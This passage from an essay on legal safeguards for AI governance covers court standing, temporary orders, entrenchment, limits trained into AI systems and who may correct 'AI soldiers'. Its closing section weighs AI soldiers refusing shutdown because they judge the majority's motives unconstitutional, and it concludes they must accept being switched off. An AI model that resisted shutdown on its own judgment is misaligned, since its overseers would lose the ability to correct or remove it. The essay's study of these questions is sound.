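Courts usually act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. The German court heard individuals but turned away two environmental associations, because the constitution didn't allow them to sue as "advocates of nature". An association for future generations or for AI safety might be turned away for the same reason. B's unborn descendants couldn't sue at all. Some of the complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, and the judges left open whether Germany owed them protection. That question matters for AI because one country's system could harm people everywhere.

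Litigation is also slow. The court decided the climate case 15 months after the law's date and gave parliament another 21 months to act. A company can publish a model in an afternoon, which is another reason for courts to review permanent AI decisions in advance.

Judges also have to handle disputed technical evidence. Germany's environmental advisers had calculated a national carbon budget from international estimates, and it would have been largely used up by 2030. The judges considered the figure too uncertain to be an exact limit. But they held that legislators must take account of even indications of serious or irreversible harm, if these are reliable enough. For AI, the best evidence may be a company's own test results, so a court would need experts who don't work for the company and the power to obtain those results.

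A temporary order can prevent irreparable harm while a court considers a case. When the German court decides whether to issue one, it generally compares the damage from wrongly refusing with the damage from wrongly granting. Suppose refusing would let a charter that violates B's rights take effect, costing B 800, while a year's delay to a lawful charter would cost A 30. If p is the chance that the charter is unlawful, an order does more good than harm when:

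p × 800 > (1 − p) × 30

The order is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 4 percent. American courts are stricter. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about whales and navy sonar, the Supreme Court required claimants to show that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. Someone who believed a new AI system had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster would struggle to meet that test, however large the disaster.

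A court's authority is also limited. Constitutional rights mainly bind governments, so B might have no constitutional claim against a company that built a dangerous system without public money. A German judge can't make another country retract a model. In the climate case, the judges held that Germany couldn't excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, but their ruling binds only Germany.

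Majorities often choose the judges. Germany's parliament elects its constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, so a group with 40 of 100 seats could block candidates it distrusted, though this could leave seats on the court empty. In December 2024, parliament wrote the court's size and its judges' 12-year terms into the constitution, but it left the two-thirds rule in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can change. If A could appoint judges by simple majority, it could wait until it had filled enough vacancies and then propose the charter.

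### Entrenchment as a form of lock-in

A right protects B against A only if A can't easily repeal it. The usual solution is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. But an entrenched rule also binds later generations who never agreed to it. If the constitution required human judges forever, B's grandchildren couldn't choose AI judges even if every citizen wanted them.

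The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that even an ordinary legislature should be able to bind its successors, within the limits of the constitution. Their example is a law against bicycles in the park, with a clause that requires two-thirds of both houses to repeal the ban. Unlike New Zealand's rule on the voting age, the clause must also cover its own repeal. A later majority might still evade the law by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area", but Posner and Vermeule think interpreters can recognise such tricks, as they do with tax avoidance.

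They argue that a government that can't easily cancel its debts may pay lower interest, and that politicians can settle a divisive question and turn to other business. B could also gain from entrenchment. A's promise of yearly payments was worth little because A could stop paying, and a law that needed 67 votes to repeal would make the promise more credible. A might still take the money back through taxes, and a judge would find that harder to identify than a renamed park.

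The danger is that the first majority can decide how hard its laws will be to repeal. With 60 votes, A could pass a law that gives an AI system control of the police and requires 90 votes to repeal. B would have no part in the decision and would need almost everyone's agreement to reverse it. If a society allows such laws at all, passing one should take at least as many votes as repealing it.

In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), the legal scholar Jakob Hohnerlein argues that broad support when a rule is adopted isn't enough to justify entrenching it, since ordinary laws also come from a democratic process and later majorities should be able to change them. He thinks the rule's content matters more. He finds it easier to justify entrenching fair elections and rights that ensure respect for individuals than cultural traditions or economic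 policies, because fair elections and these rights help make majority decisions acceptable to everyone.

By this standard, a society could entrench the right to vote again on any AI system that governs people, and perhaps the right to appeal to a human. It shouldn't entrench a limit on the computing power used to train models, which may be wise today but pointless in five years. The charter would clearly fail the standard. Groups would still dispute borderline cases. For example, B might call human-run schools a matter of respect, while A might call them a cultural tradition.

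Some constitutions contain clauses that even a unanimous vote cannot lawfully amend. Germany's protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy, and others protect secularism or republican government. Critics object that such clauses take from citizens the power to decide what kind of society they want. The objection is weaker where a clause only keeps later votes possible, the one kind of permanent rule that Kelsen's theory could allow. But judges can interpret even that clause broadly, and Hohnerlein points out that parliament then cannot overrule them. A less drastic option is to allow amendments but require a very large majority, several votes and an election between them.

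Formal rules are only part of the problem. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, show that politicians can make a policy just as hard to reverse without touching the rules for repealing it. They describe three ways of doing this:

- strengthening allies or weakening opponents, as when Wisconsin's Republicans restricted public-sector unions in 2011
- changing who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law
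- moving decisions to a body that favours one's own side, such as a sympathetic agency

American Social Security has no special legal protection, but its millions of beneficiaries defend it. An AI system could become permanent in a similar way if the government gave contracts to companies that then campaigned to keep it, or moved decisions about it to an agency that relied on its advice. A court that looked only for unamendable clauses would miss this. The German climate order suggests that judges can examine a law's practical effects on later choices, but Levinson and Sachs doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between entrenchment and ordinary politics. Few people would want a court to stop a government from creating a popular pension because it would be hard to repeal.

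### Fixed limits inside AI systems

A society could also build limits into the AI systems themselves. Anthropic drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the principles it used to train Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to follow certain rules even when most users would prefer that it didn't.

A system can treat such a rule as a consideration to weigh or as a limit it must not cross. Suppose it has to recommend one of two school policies. The first brings a total gain of 300 but closes B's religious schools, while the second brings 200 and closes none. If the system subtracts 50 for violating religious freedom, it still recommends the first policy, by 250 to 200. If it treats religious freedom as a limit, it recommends the second.

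Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose limits of this kind. They want developers to train AI systems to be competent and to meet fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people's averaged preferences are. A system that can't help without breaking these standards should refuse. Different groups could still have systems that reflect their own languages, customs and legitimate choices between values.

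This floor would protect B from lies and bribery, but not from the charter, which would be lawful once A had passed it. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everyone, not that every law is just. They also chose standards that outsiders can test, such as the accuracy of a system's forecasts. Outsiders have no similar test for whether a school policy violates religious freedom, so a floor of rights would depend much more on whoever wrote and interpreted it.

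*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to apply general language and past examples to cases that nobody foresaw. When the text and examples support several answers, both need a further principle to choose between them, which raises the question of whose values that principle should reflect. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought rule-makers can't settle everything in advance because they don't know all the facts and haven't fully decided what they want.

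The comparison is helpful, but judges are easier to correct. A litigant who loses can appeal to different judges, who may see the case differently. If every office uses copies of the same model, an appeal may repeat the mistake. B would be safer if it could appeal to a human court, or at least to a model that a different developer had trained on principles B helped to write.

### Who corrects the guardian

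Another proposal in the handover debate is to build AI soldiers loyal to democracy, which would give AI a much larger role. Requiring several officials to approve every order to obedient AI soldiers would be a simpler safeguard against a coup, but the officials could agree to share power among themselves. In theory, each order could require signatures from 51 percent of voters, but this would be impractical and wouldn't help B, since A has 60 percent.

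The AI soldiers would therefore need to protect B's rights as well as majority rule. People would have to tell them what those rights were and correct them if they misunderstood. Waldron observes that every system of appeals ends with someone whose decision is final. With an AI guardian, the kind of risk B faces depends on which person or group has that final say.

| Who can correct the AI soldiers | Risk for B |
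|---|---|
| Nobody | A mistake about B's rights could last forever |
| A simple majority | A could order them to enforce the charter |
| A constitutional court | A could gain control of them by appointing the judges |
| Two-thirds of voters | A could block a correction that B needs |

It would probably be safest to have different voting rules for switching off the AI soldiers and for changing what they protect. A simple majority could replace them with human soldiers at any time, but changing their instructions would take two-thirds of voters and a majority of B. A could then remove B's AI protection but couldn't turn the AI soldiers against B, and human soldiers could still refuse to enforce the charter. This works only if the country keeps training enough human soldiers.

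The AI soldiers would also have to accept being switched off. If they could refuse shutdown because they judged the majority's motives unconstitutional, they might save B from a coup. But no vote could remove them if they were wrong, and B's safety would depend on how well their developers had understood B's rights.
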